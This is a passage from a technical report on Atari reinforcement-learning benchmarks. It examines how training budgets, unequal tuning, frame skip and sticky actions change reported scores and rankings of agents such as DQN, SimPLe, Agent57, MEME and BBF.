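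Castro, who co-wrote that 2021 paper, now argues for paying less attention to summaries and more to individual games. He still uses the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals himself, so the disagreement is mainly about what benchmarks are for. Researchers who want to understand a method well enough to use it on a new problem need to know which games improved and what those games have in common. A performance profile doesn't show this because it combines all the games. Castro also points out that the best settings for a method vary from game to game, which makes any overall ranking less general than it looks.

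However, comparing results game by game makes a false alarm more likely. If a researcher compares two identical methods on 26 games, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, there is a 74% chance that at least one game will show a difference that isn't real. With five runs per game, it's easy to come up with an explanation for a difference that arose by chance.

Feigenbaum and colleagues trained each agent five times per game and found that MeanQ-BBF raised the interquartile mean from BBF's 84% to 96%. But it scored much lower than BBF in two games, with 187 points instead of 342 in Breakout and 2,497 instead of 5,344 in Kangaroo. The Breakout drop is about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages), so it is probably real. The Kangaroo drop is only about 1.5 times its standard error because both agents' scores varied widely between runs,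 and five more runs could easily erase it.

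## Do unequal training budgets decide which agent wins?

MeanQ-BBF's lead over BBF had a price. Both agents played each game for the same 100,000 steps, but Feigenbaum and colleagues needed about eight times as many hours on graphics processors (GPUs) to train MeanQ-BBF. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on which budget the two agents should share. There are three:

- Experience is the amount of play the agent learns from, counted in game frames or agent steps.
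- Computation is the work of learning from that play. It grows with the size of the network and the number of updates to it, and researchers often measure it in GPU-hours.
- Tuning is the search for good settings before the final runs. It depends on how many settings the researchers try, and on which games.

Atari 100k fixes only the first.

### Frames, steps and days

The standard training budget of 200 million game frames is 38.6 days of play, or 50 million agent steps at the usual frame skip of 4. The Atari 100k budget is 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours of play.

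Even experts can get these conversions wrong. Castro says 200 million frames take around 38 hours to play, but Machado and colleagues say 38 days. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) also arrive at more than 38 days in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*. Thirty-eight hours would cover only about 8 million frames.

Mistaking steps for frames misstates the amount of training by a factor of four, and that much extra training can raise a score a lot. In tests by Machado and colleagues, DQN averaged 694 points in the shooting game Beam Rider after 10 million frames and 4,552 after 50 million. A reader who missed the difference in units could easily credit a gap like that to a better learning method.

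Setting the training budget in episodes is worse, because in many games a better player survives longer and so gets more experience from each episode. The first ALE benchmarks trained every agent for a fixed number of episodes. If one agent survives for a minute on average and another for three, 1,000 episodes give the first 3.6 million frames and the second 10.8 million. An agent that improves early therefore gets more training, which widens its lead. The effect can reverse in Pong, where an agent that wins easily reaches 21 points sooner than one in a close match.

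### From 200 million frames to 90 billion

Some later Atari agents learned from far more play than DQN did. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) gives 200 million frames for both DQN and Rainbow. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) lists the frame counts of three stronger agents: MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game; Agent57, which switches between more and less exploratory ways of playing; and MEME, the paper's own faster-learning version of Agent57.

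| Agent | Game frames per game | Playing time | Median score | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 39 days | 94% (49 games) | – |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 39 days | 227% | – |
| MEME | 200 million | 39 days | 848% | 54 of 57 |
| MuZero | 200 million | 39 days | 1,006% | 49 of 57 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 193 days | 1,185% | 57 of 57 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% | 51 of 57 |
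| Agent57 | 90 billion | 47.5 years | 1,933% | 57 of 57 |

Nobody waits 47 years for a result, because such agents play many copies of the game at once.

Agent57's median is about twenty times DQN's, but it had 450 times as much experience, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from a better method and how much from longer training. The same problem affects the comparison between Rainbow and the 20-billion-frame MuZero, which had a hundred times as many frames. The two MuZero rows come from different papers, so they may differ in more than frame count. MEME is a better example of how extra experience affects a single agent. Its median rose by about 40% with five times as many frames.

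DQN would probably not have matched Agent57 even with more training frames. When Machado and colleagues doubled DQN's training from 100 million to 200 million frames, its score rose significantly in only 18 of 60 games. With five runs per game, they may have missed some smaller gains, but DQN's scores were clearly levelling off in many games.

Agent57's best-known result also depended on very long training. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. It beat that reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames, which would only have tied it with MuZero. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of the run, so the agent has trouble working out which early mistake slowed it down.

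But MuZero trained on 20 billion frames and still played no better than a random player in the maze game Venture. Agent57 therefore owed its result to its method as well as its budget. Agent57's developers also reported its best scores, a practice that tends to favour longer runs.

The "200x" in the title of the MEME paper compares the two agents on their slowest games. MEME needed 390 million frames to pass the human reference on every game, and Agent57 needed 78 billion. The reduction in frames for individual games ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME on eight games, including Skiing, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, which had been among the slowest for Agent57. That choice may have raised the 200x figure a lot, because the figure depends on the slowest games.

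"Faster" here means in fewer frames. MEME does more computation per frame than Agent57 did because it reuses each stored piece of experience more often, about six times on average.

### How SimPLe lost its lead over Rainbow

SimPLe, the agent introduced with the Atari 100k benchmark, shows how much tuning can matter. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) built it in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* to practise almost entirely inside an imitation of the game. A network first learns from a batch of random play to predict the next screen and reward. The agent practises for about 800,000 steps inside these predictions, then plays another 6,400 steps of the real game to improve them. After 15 rounds, SimPLe had taken 102,400 real steps, or 114 minutes of play, and 15.2 million simulated ones.

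"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" compared SimPLe with Rainbow on 26 games and reported that SimPLe learned from less play in almost all of them. In more than half, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps in the real game to reach SimPLe's score. In Freeway, Rainbow needed more than ten times as many.

Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a budget ten times that of the main comparison, keeping the settings that did best on one game, Pong, after a million steps. With these settings, Rainbow collected 20,000 steps before it began to learn and then updated its network once every four steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, that wait takes up 20% of the budget instead of 2%, and the remaining 80,000 steps allow only 20,000 updates.

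The search included a shorter wait of 500 steps and an update after every step, so a search at 100,000 steps might well have picked those settings. If the team tried every combination of the values they list, with five runs each, the search took 480 million agent steps, none of which count towards the 100,000.

van Hasselt and colleagues retuned Rainbow for the shorter budget, and the result was DER, the agent that later outscored CURL. DER starts learning after 1,600 steps and updates after every step, which gives it about 98,000 updates. It also adds up actual points over 20 steps instead of three, and has a smaller network. DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was roughly 25% ahead at 100,000. They report that it won 17 of the 26 games, although their table of scores shows 16 wins.

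A further experiment indicates that the number of updates mattered. DER did much worse when it updated only every four steps. It also did significantly worse when each of these rarer updates used four times as many stored examples, keeping the total number of examples the same.

In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) made a similar change to Rainbow, updating it eight times after every step. This version scored higher than SimPLe in 13 games and lower in 13. Kielak argues that SimPLe's apparent advantage came mainly from extra updates, since it practised on about 125 imagined steps for every real one, while standard Rainbow updated once every four real steps.

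By then, SimPLe had improved too. Kaiser and colleagues had trained its prediction network five times as long, which raised its scores in many games without using any more real play. Against these newer scores, DER also wins 13 games and loses 13, as they acknowledge in the revised paper. Some of the individual results are far from even:

| Game | SimPLe (revised) | Rainbow, tuned on Pong | DER | Rainbow, eight updates per step |
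|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.7 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| Hero | 2,657 | 2,676 | 6,857 | 6,459 |
| Road Runner | 5,641 | 524 | 9,600 | 2,697 |
| Pong | 12.8 | −19.5 | −19.3 | 1.3 |
| Crazy Climber | 62,584 | 12,558 | 16,185 | 21,328 |

Both retuned Rainbows beat SimPLe in Freeway, which had been its best case, but SimPLe kept a large lead in Crazy Climber and Pong. Castro still cites this as a case where proper tuning made Rainbow significantly stronger than SimPLe, though the first comparison supports that better than the later one. The evidence supports a tie in games won, and it no longer supports the original claim that SimPLe needed much less play than a well-tuned rival.

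The tuning was unequal in another way, because Kaiser and colleagues compared several versions of SimPLe across the full set of games but searched for Rainbow's settings only on Pong. This may not have been deliberate. People who invent a method naturally spend more time on it than on the one they want to beat, and in 2019 few researchers had tried to train Rainbow on two hours of play.

### Stopping earlier can change the winner

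Even with equal experience, the ranking can depend on when training stops. Machado and colleagues tested DQN and the version of Sarsa with hand-designed features under the same rules, and published scores at several points during training:

| Game | Sarsa, 10 million frames | DQN, 10 million | Sarsa, 200 million | DQN, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,088 | 1,733 | 4,395 | 2,867 |
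| Beam Rider | 1,149 | 694 | 2,232 | 5,701 |
| Freeway | 28.7 | 13.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Seaquest | 748 | 312 | 1,403 | 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | 458 | 212 | 760 | 824 |

Sarsa leads in all five games at 10 million frames, but DQN leads in four of them at 200 million. DQN's runs varied so much in Seaquest and Space Invaders that its leads there may be luck. Across all 60 games, DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% at 10 million frames, and the two methods were about equal by 100 million. Sarsa starts with a ready-made description of the screen, while DQN has to learn its own, which takes time but can lead to higher scores later.

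SimPLe's early advantage faded in a similar way. Its scores stopped improving at around 500,000 steps, by which time PPO, a standard method that learns without predicting the game, had caught up. The two methods it was compared against, PPO and Rainbow, also changed places. In Road Runner, PPO led Rainbow by 1,430 to 524 after 100,000 steps, but Rainbow led by 18,415 to 5,750 after 500,000. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned this version of Rainbow for training runs of a million steps, so its slow start is not surprising.

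Castro cites a broader test by Ceron and colleagues (2024), who tried many settings and found that these can change how the methods rank. The ranking can also be highly sensitive to the length of training. This is a problem because researchers have used training budgets of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames. Castro suspects that they usually chose a budget based on how much computation they had available, and somewhat arbitrarily.

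A short training budget also affects which games researchers include in a benchmark. Kaiser and colleagues chose their 26 games because SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play in them within 100,000 steps. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small budget steers researchers towards games that are easy to explore, and probably rules out any real learning in the hard ones. Agents can therefore rank high on Atari 100k without being able to find rewards that are thousands of steps away.

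The most relevant ranking is the one at the budget a user has, whether that is two hours of data or weeks in a simulator. A result from one budget shouldn't be taken as evidence that a method learns better in general. One way to guard against this mistake is to train for longer than the benchmark requires. According to Castro, BBF's developers did so to check that their agent wasn't fitted to 100,000 steps and could keep improving.

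### Equal frames, unequal computation

DQN and its descendants store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so researchers can increase the number of updates without extra play. DQN makes one update every four steps. BBF performs best with eight updates per step, which is 32 times as many, and its network is also much larger. A language model can likewise generate more reasoning before each move without using more game steps.

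More frequent updates explain part of another reported advance. Episodic Backward Update (EBU) is a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes from end to beginning, so that it quickly learns which moves led to a reward. With 10 million frames of training, EBU's published scores beat standard DQN's in 20 of 25 games. When Kielak let DQN update after every step, as EBU does, EBU won 14 of the 25, which is close to an even split.

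The MeanQ-BBF experiment has a more useful control. Besides BBF and the five-network MeanQ-BBF, Feigenbaum and colleagues trained a single BBF network about as large as all five together. All three agents made two updates per step and had the same 100,000 steps of play:

| Agent | Network parameters | GPU-hours, relative to BBF | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 1 | 84% |
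| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 8.1 | 96% |
| Scaled BBF | 210 million | 14.0 | 72% |

MeanQ-BBF has five times as many parameters as BBF but takes more than five times as much computation to train. Each of its five networks learns from its own batch of stored examples, and all five estimate the value of the next screens in every batch, so MeanQ-BBF needs 25 sets of estimates where BBF needs one.

Scaled BBF had the largest computation budget and the lowest score, so extra computation doesn't guarantee a better result. The experiment supports using that computation for five networks instead of one large one.

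On the published evidence, MeanQ-BBF scores higher than BBF with the same amount of play, but nobody knows whether it would win with the same computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues used two updates per step because their computing resources were limited. Someone with eight times the GPU-hours could instead run ordinary BBF at the preferred setting of eight updates per step, about four times as many. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to benefit from more updates too, and it may, but they didn't test either agent at that setting.

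### Is using more computation an advance?

Many researchers would say that these differences in computation are no reason to discount a result, because Atari 100k measures how much an agent gets out of two hours of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues define planning as the use of extra computation, without extra data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. Similarly, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues count Agent57's ability to keep improving with more computation as a strength.

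This argument has a lot of merit because making good use of more computation is hard, as the failure of Scaled BBF shows. MEME needed several changes to stay stable while it learned more from each frame, including a rule that ignores some updates when the network has drifted too far from an older copy of itself. A researcher who finds such a change has learned something that more computation alone would not have provided.

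But the argument only works if the older method had the same opportunity to use computation. A new method deserves credit for the part of its gain that a rival can't match by making more updates. SimPLe used computation in a new way, but the older Rainbow method then reached a similar level by making more updates. According to Kielak, the full version of SimPLe needs more than three weeks to train on 100,000 steps, while Rainbow with eight updates per step finishes within 24 hours on eight processor cores.

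The value of saving frames also depends on how long each frame takes to produce. Kaiser and colleagues report that the ALE, which runs the real games, takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, while SimPLe's prediction network takes about 32 milliseconds per frame. For anyone who only wanted a good Atari player, playing the real game for longer would make more sense.

Frames take much longer to collect when a machine has to act in real time. Zhou and colleagues built a system in which an agent watches an Atari game through a camera and plays it on a separate computer through an emulated keyboard. Collecting 200 million frames on this system takes more than 38 days, however fast the processor is. Training in a simulator first did not easily solve this problem, because their simulator-trained agent did far worse on the real equipment. DQN trained directly on the equipment reached about 49% of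 human-level performance after 10 million training steps. For a system like this, using eight times the GPU-hours could be reasonable if the agent learns from less play.

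## How does frame skip change what an agent can score?

An Atari agent usually repeats each action for four game frames, but researchers can change this setting, called frame skip. Changing it affects how much play each step covers, how fast the agent can react and how many decisions separate an action from its reward. The same learning method can therefore score very differently in the same game when the frame skip changes.

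### From sixteen frames to one decision

Suppose an agent plays Breakout with the usual frame skip of 4, and its first choice is "left". The emulator holds the joystick left for frames 1 to 4 and adds up any points won. The software throws away the images from frames 1 and 2, then merges frames 3 and 4 into one picture by keeping the higher value of each pixel (max pooling). The agent then makes its next choice, which covers frames 5 to 8.

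Merging two neighbouring frames deals with objects that blink because the Atari 2600 could not always draw everything at once. Sygnowski and Michalewski explain in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) that enemy shots in Space Invaders appear only in every second frame. An agent that saw only frames 4, 8 and 12 might never see a shot. Mnih and colleagues had this problem with their first DQN in 2013, and used a skip of 3 for that one game to make the lasers visible. Merging is a simpler solution, because a bright shot that appears in either frame also appears in the merged picture.

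One picture shows where the ball is, but not which way it is moving. The software therefore gives the agent a stack of the four latest merged pictures, from frames 3–4, 7–8, 11–12 and 15–16. Each decision uses half of the last 16 frames, which span about a quarter of a second of play. Skipping and stacking are separate settings, but doubling the skip also doubles the time the stack covers.

Castro lists today's defaults as a frame skip of four, a merge of two frames and a stack of four frames. The ALE's first users instead held each action for five frames. *JAXtari* (2026), which describes a faster version of the ALE, keeps the defaults Castro lists for agents that learn from the screen.

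### What do long and short skips make easier?

Frame skipping began as a way to save computation. Running the emulator for one frame takes much less computation than running the network, so an agent that chooses an action only every k frames can play roughly k times as many games in about the same time.

A longer skip also puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward. DQN values points 1% less for each decision of delay. With a skip of 1, a reward ten seconds away is 600 decisions away, and the agent would value it at about 0.2% of its full worth. With a skip of 4, it is 150 decisions away and valued at about 22%, and with a skip of 20, it is 30 decisions away and valued at about 74%. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports that a skip of 4 significantly improved learning in two-player Atari games, and gives shorter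 delays as a reason. In Space Invaders, for example, a shot takes many frames to reach its target.

A longer frame skip also helps random exploration reach further. An agent that picks left or right at random 60 times a second mostly stays close to where it started. If it moves one pixel per frame, its typical distance from the start after ten seconds is about 24 pixels. This rises to about 49 with a skip of 4 and 110 with a skip of 20.

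A higher frame skip slows an agent's reactions. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the shooting game Assault, an enemy projectile can hit the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. In that time, an agent can make about three decisions with a skip of 4, and possibly none with a skip of 20.

Tests of newer agents also use frame skip. Fu and colleagues test models that handle both images and text on 20 Atari games, holding each action for three frames and pausing the game while the model generates its response. The model can output up to ten actions at once, so up to 30 frames can pass before it receives any of the results. They describe the three-frame hold as ten actions per second because they assume the ALE runs at 30 frames per second. At the console's own speed of 60 frames per second, it would be 20 actions per second.

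Very short skips let agents play in ways that no person could keep up. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (2014), Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues evolved the HNeat agents compared with DQN earlier in this report. These agents could act on every frame. In Beam Rider, one flicked the joystick left and right so quickly that it stayed between two lanes, where enemies couldn't hit it. In Gopher, another found a loop that could earn points forever but needed very quick reactions. A longer skip would rule out some of these tricks, so scores at different skips partly measure different skills.

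### Acting once every three seconds

In the best-known test of frame skip, *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) included values far above the usual ones. They trained agents on six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180, five times for each combination. These numbers exclude the first frame of each action, so at 0 the agent makes a new decision on every frame, and at 180 it makes one about every three seconds.

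The method, ESP, evolves small neural networks by testing many of them and building new ones from the parts that did well. The networks received the positions of known objects rather than raw images. Each run lasted 200 generations of 100 episodes.

In Breakout and Pong, agents scored highest with no skipping, which is not surprising because the player has to meet a moving ball. With a skip of 180 frames, they always scored 0 in Breakout. In the other four games, agents scored higher with long skips, and their best Seaquest scores came with a skip of 180. Braylan and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long skip has fewer situations to learn about and tries a wider range of behaviour.

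They also compared their best skip for each game with earlier methods. In this table, the DQN averages are the ones they used, and the best DQN episodes come from the paper by Mnih and colleagues:

| Game | Best skip | ESP | HNeat | DQN, average | DQN, best episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 1,737 | 4,092 | 5,184 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 168 | 225 |
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 20 | 21 |
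| Q\*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 2,165 | 1,952 | 4,500 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 2,508 | 1,705 | 1,740 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 1,481 | 581 | 1,075 |

ESP's score for a run is the highest score from any episode so far, so its final score is the best of 20,000 episodes. The table gives the average final score over five runs. This doesn't obviously favour any of the four frame skips, since all were scored the same way. But it does favour ESP over DQN, whose scores in the original comparison were ordinary averages.

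Braylan and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The Q\*bert claim is weak, because DQN's best episode scored 4,500, well above ESP's 3,380. ESP also had more training than HNeat, which ran for 150 generations. After the same number of generations, ESP had reached only 2,020 in Q\*bert, slightly less than HNeat. The Space Invaders claim is stronger, because ESP had already reached 1,835 after 150 generations, more than HNeat's score and DQN's best episode.

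The results for very long skips also call for caution because these games played out the same way every time, so an agent could do well by finding one good sequence of moves. Episodes could last up to 50,000 frames, which is 50,000 decisions without skipping but about 276 at a skip of 180. Some of the gain may come from having a much shorter sequence to get right.

### Why can repeating an action help?

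An Atari agent that chooses among 18 actions on each of four frames has 18⁴, or 104,976, possible sequences. If it must repeat one action for all four frames, it has only 18. This restriction can lower a perfect player's score but never raise it, though it may help a player that is still learning. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) work out a limit for each effect in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*.

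They begin with what they call the price of inertia. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a once in situation s and then plays perfectly. Let Q\*(s, aa) be the same total if it takes the action twice before playing perfectly. The price of inertia is the largest possible loss from that one repetition:

Δ = the maximum, over all s and a, of Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, aa)

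In Breakout, moving left for one frame too many usually costs nothing, but it can cost a life just before the ball arrives. If the agent holds every action for d frames, and γ is the discount per frame, even the best possible play loses at most:

Δ × (1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ))

This is zero when d is 1, and it grows with d.

The other loss comes from imperfect learning. Suppose each of the agent's estimates of future reward is wrong by at most ε. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it may choose slightly wrongly at every decision. The total loss from these mistakes is at most:

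2ε × γᵈ / (1 − γᵈ)

This shrinks as d grows, because an agent that decides less often has fewer chances to go wrong. With γ = 0.99, the two limits and their sum look like this:

| Frame skip | Limit on loss from repeating | Limit on loss from errors | Sum if Δ = 0.1, ε = 1 | Sum if Δ = 5, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 198 ε | 198 | 198 |
| 4 | 75 Δ | 49 ε | 56 | 426 |
| 20 | 95 Δ | 9 ε | 19 | 486 |

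As the skip grows, the limit falls from 198 to 19 when repeating an action does little harm, but more than doubles when one extra repetition can be disastrous. These limits are worst cases rather than predicted scores, because a single deadly moment anywhere in a game makes Δ large, even if holding an action is harmless almost everywhere else. The figures in the table also depend on the estimates being equally accurate at every skip, which may not be true.

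Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested frame skipping on tasks outside Atari. In a grid world with penalty pits, the best achievable score fell steadily as the skip grew, but an agent with imperfect estimates learned best with some skipping. In a soccer simulation, they trained a defender with settings tuned for a skip of 1. It learned to play only slightly better than random with that skip, but with a skip of 32 it outperformed a defender from a team that had won the RoboCup robot soccer competition.

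The benefit of frame skip does not seem to come only from a shorter planning horizon. In Acrobot, an agent must swing a two-part arm above a line in as few steps as possible. Lowering γ to 0.99, which reduces the weight the agent gives to distant rewards, saved about 12 steps. Holding each action for five steps without changing γ worked better, and combining the two worked best.

### The best skip depends on the agent too

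Braylan's results might suggest that Seaquest is simply a game for long skips. Other agents don't bear this out. Sygnowski and Michalewski trained networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of its screen. Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran (2016), in *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*, trained a version of DQN that sees the screen. Their Seaquest scores moved in different directions:

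| Agent | Skip 4 | Skip 8 | Skip 20 | Skip 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small memory-reading network | 1,360 | 2,064 | – | 2,093 |
| Larger memory-reading network | 2,680 | 2,284 | – | 2,044 |
| DQN | 5,450 | – | 1,707 | – |

The small network gained from longer skips, while the larger one and DQN did best with a skip of 4. These scores all come from the best test period during training, so luck has raised them. When Sygnowski and Michalewski retested their best Breakout networks with new random seeds, the scores dropped by about 30%. Differences of that size in the first two rows may mean little, but DQN's fall from 5,450 to 1,707 is much larger.

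In 2025, Castro varied DQN's frame skip and number of stacked frames on the five Atari-5 games, training each version with five seeds. His learning curves, with 95% confidence intervals, show that both settings can greatly affect DQN's score.

He takes this as evidence that the screen does not show everything the agent needs to know about the game. If one picture were enough, a longer stack should not help. The results for stacking support this argument better than the results for skipping, because even an agent that knew the complete state of the game could play worse with a longer skip, since it would react more slowly.

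Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubled the number of actions available to DQN so that it could choose to hold each move for either 4 or 20 frames. This agent scored 10,458 in Seaquest, compared with 5,450 for an equally large network with a fixed skip of 4. It also scored higher in Space Invaders (2,796 compared with 1,189) and Alien (3,114 compared with 2,085). In Seaquest it chose to hold its move for 20 frames about 70% of the time, which fits the idea that a player needs quick reactions only occasionally.

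The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers measured training in decisions rather than frames. When 70% of actions are long, a decision averages about 15 frames, so the new agent may have trained on nearly four times as many frames as standard DQN. The extra frames can't be the whole explanation, because DQN with a fixed skip of 20 got even more frames per decision and did badly.

### A skip of 4 that was really 16

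Researchers can also change the frame skip by accident. The current ALE uses a frame skip of 4 by default, and many training programs add their own skip of 4 through a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and the game. With both switched on, the wrapper sends each action to the ALE four times, and the ALE repeats it for four frames each time, so the agent makes only one decision every 16 frames.

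Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, disclose exactly this in their experiments. Their method, OPR, adds a small bonus to PPO's rewards for actions that were common in the agent's own best episodes. They trained it for 10 million agent steps per game. A reader who assumed the usual skip would get several things wrong:

| | With a skip of 4 | With a skip of 16 |
|---|---|---|
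| Decisions per second | 15 | 3.75 |
| Game frames in 10 million steps | 40 million | 160 million |
| Playing time | 7.7 days | 30.9 days |
| Time covered by four stacked pictures | 0.27 seconds | 1.07 seconds |

A double skip can also prevent frame merging from working. If the built-in skip passes on only its last image, the wrapper receives frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 and merges the last two. An object that appears only in odd-numbered frames is missing from both.

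OPR had a median human-normalised score of 148.4% over 49 games, compared with 82.0% for published PPO results. Pham and colleagues correctly say that OPR made one fifth as many decisions as the older agents, but it used four fifths as many frames (160 million compared with 200 million). They acknowledge the difference and describe the comparison as "not matched sample efficiency".

We can't tell whether the longer skip helped or hurt, because all of the paper's own runs used it. Those runs do allow a fairer comparison with plain PPO. On a set of ten games, with the same network and the same skip of 16, OPR averaged 146.6% and PPO 142.7%. OPR's lead ranged from −43 to +51 percentage points between seeds, so a four-point difference is weak evidence of improvement. Much of the gap between OPR and the published PPO score probably comes from the network. On the same ten games, switching from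 the older, smaller network to the paper's raised PPO's median from 56.4% to 152.6% without any bonus.

The double skip is easy to avoid once you know about it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes starting from the "NoFrameskip" version of each game, which delivers all 60 frames per second, and then applying a single skip of 4. Dividing the emulator's frame count by the number of agent steps would reveal a double skip.

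### Should researchers tune the skip for each game?

Whether it is fair to choose a frame skip for each game depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone who builds a controller for one machine would naturally choose how often it acts. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a car that could choose a new action every millisecond but may drive just as well on typical roads choosing one every ten milliseconds. If the claim is only that an agent plays Seaquest well, a skip chosen for Seaquest is a legitimate part of the agent.

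Choosing the best frame skip for each game is harder to defend in a claim about general learning ability, because it gives the agent information about how quickly it has to react in that game. Bellemare and colleagues wanted researchers to test on games they had not tuned on. Using one skip for all games meets that standard, but Braylan's choice of the best of four for each game does not. Picking the best setting for each game also makes the scores depend partly on luck, as it did with SUNRISE. And it understates the training, because ESP's score in each game comes from 100,000 episodes, while finding the best skip took 400,000.

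A method can avoid this objection by finding the skip itself, as long as the play it uses for the search counts towards its training budget. The DQN that chooses between skips of 4 and 20 picks one in every situation, and it has the same two options in all three games. In the soccer task, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues had a program try different skips for whole episodes and gradually favour the ones that worked. It quickly settled on 31 as the best of its options. Their attempts to adjust the skip within an episode were less successful, and even the best did clearly worse than a fixed skip of 32.

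The 2013 exception for Space Invaders was a much smaller piece of game-specific tuning. Mnih and colleagues disclosed it, and their reason for it didn't depend on trying several skips and keeping the best score. But somebody still had to notice that the game's lasers were invisible. Merging neighbouring frames applies the same rule to every game, so researchers no longer need to know in advance which games have blinking objects.

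## How far do randomness, lives and time limits move a score?

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and neither did the original ALE, so in almost every game the same buttons pressed on the same frames always produced the same score. The agents that Braylan and colleagues trained with very long frame skips may therefore have needed only one good sequence of moves.

Researchers have since added randomness to the games in different ways. They also disagree about when an episode should end and which buttons an agent should be able to press. Any of these rules can change a score even when the learning method stays the same.

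### The Brute, an agent that memorises buttons

Machado and colleagues used an agent called the Brute to test how well an agent can score from memory alone. The Brute keeps a tree of all the sequences of button presses it has tried and the points they earned, but never learns to interpret the screen. Without randomness, one try shows exactly how many points a sequence earns. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found, occasionally presses a random button along the way, and switches to the new sequence if it earns more.

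After 50 million game frames, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but much less than DQN in three other games. In an earlier, different test, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

To stop this kind of memorisation, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the ALE. On every game frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the action from the frame before instead of the one the agent has just chosen. If the agent sticks to its new choice, the probability that the action starts exactly k frames late is:

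0.75 × 0.25ᵏ

The new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19% and two frames late in 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame. The 2017 version of the paper swaps 0.25 and 0.75 in its formula, giving 0.75ᵏ × 0.25, which would mean an average delay of three frames. The later journal version corrects this.

A delay of one frame is only a sixtieth of a second, but it can ruin a memorised sequence. Each button change has a 75% chance of happening on time, so a sequence with 20 changes has all of them on time in only 0.3% of attempts (0.75²⁰). With the frame skip of 5 used in these tests, an agent could make 20 changes in under two seconds.

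| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. Its 81 points in Seaquest are close to the 68 that random play earns. DQN's scores changed little, with the largest drop being 11% in Asterix. DQN bases each decision on the screen, so it can correct for an action that started late.

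When Machado and colleagues tested Sarsa with hand-designed features, its scores fell by 10% to 19% under sticky actions in four of the five games, although they concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. With 24 runs each with and without sticky actions, the drops in Asterix and Space Invaders are too large to be chance. We can't tell from this whether Sarsa had partly memorised those games or whether less precise control made them harder to play.

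### Random waiting and human starting positions

Before sticky actions, researchers mostly varied the start of the game. Mnih and colleagues began each test with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. That gives at most 31 starting points. The game is still predictable after the wait, so an agent could in principle memorise a separate sequence of moves for each starting point. In Freeway, the waiting makes no difference.

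Other researchers started their agents from positions in a human's game. This tests an agent in more varied situations, but somebody has to choose the positions, and the game is just as predictable afterwards. It also changes what a score means, because an agent that takes over late in a Pong match can't score the full 21 points. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still do well under either rule.

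Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones throughout the game. This stops memorisation, but it can also hurt agents that play well. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid, and a single random hop over the edge can lose a life. Sticky actions do less harm because the agent can switch actions in advance. If it selects "do nothing" before the character lands near the edge, the earlier hop will probably not repeat for long enough to carry it over.

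Training with randomness can also lower an agent's scores in a test that has none. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that compared two versions of an evolved agent on 61 games. The version trained with some randomness did worse than the other when the games were fully predictable, but held up better when they weren't. Scores from predictable games alone would therefore favour the version that is less robust to randomness.

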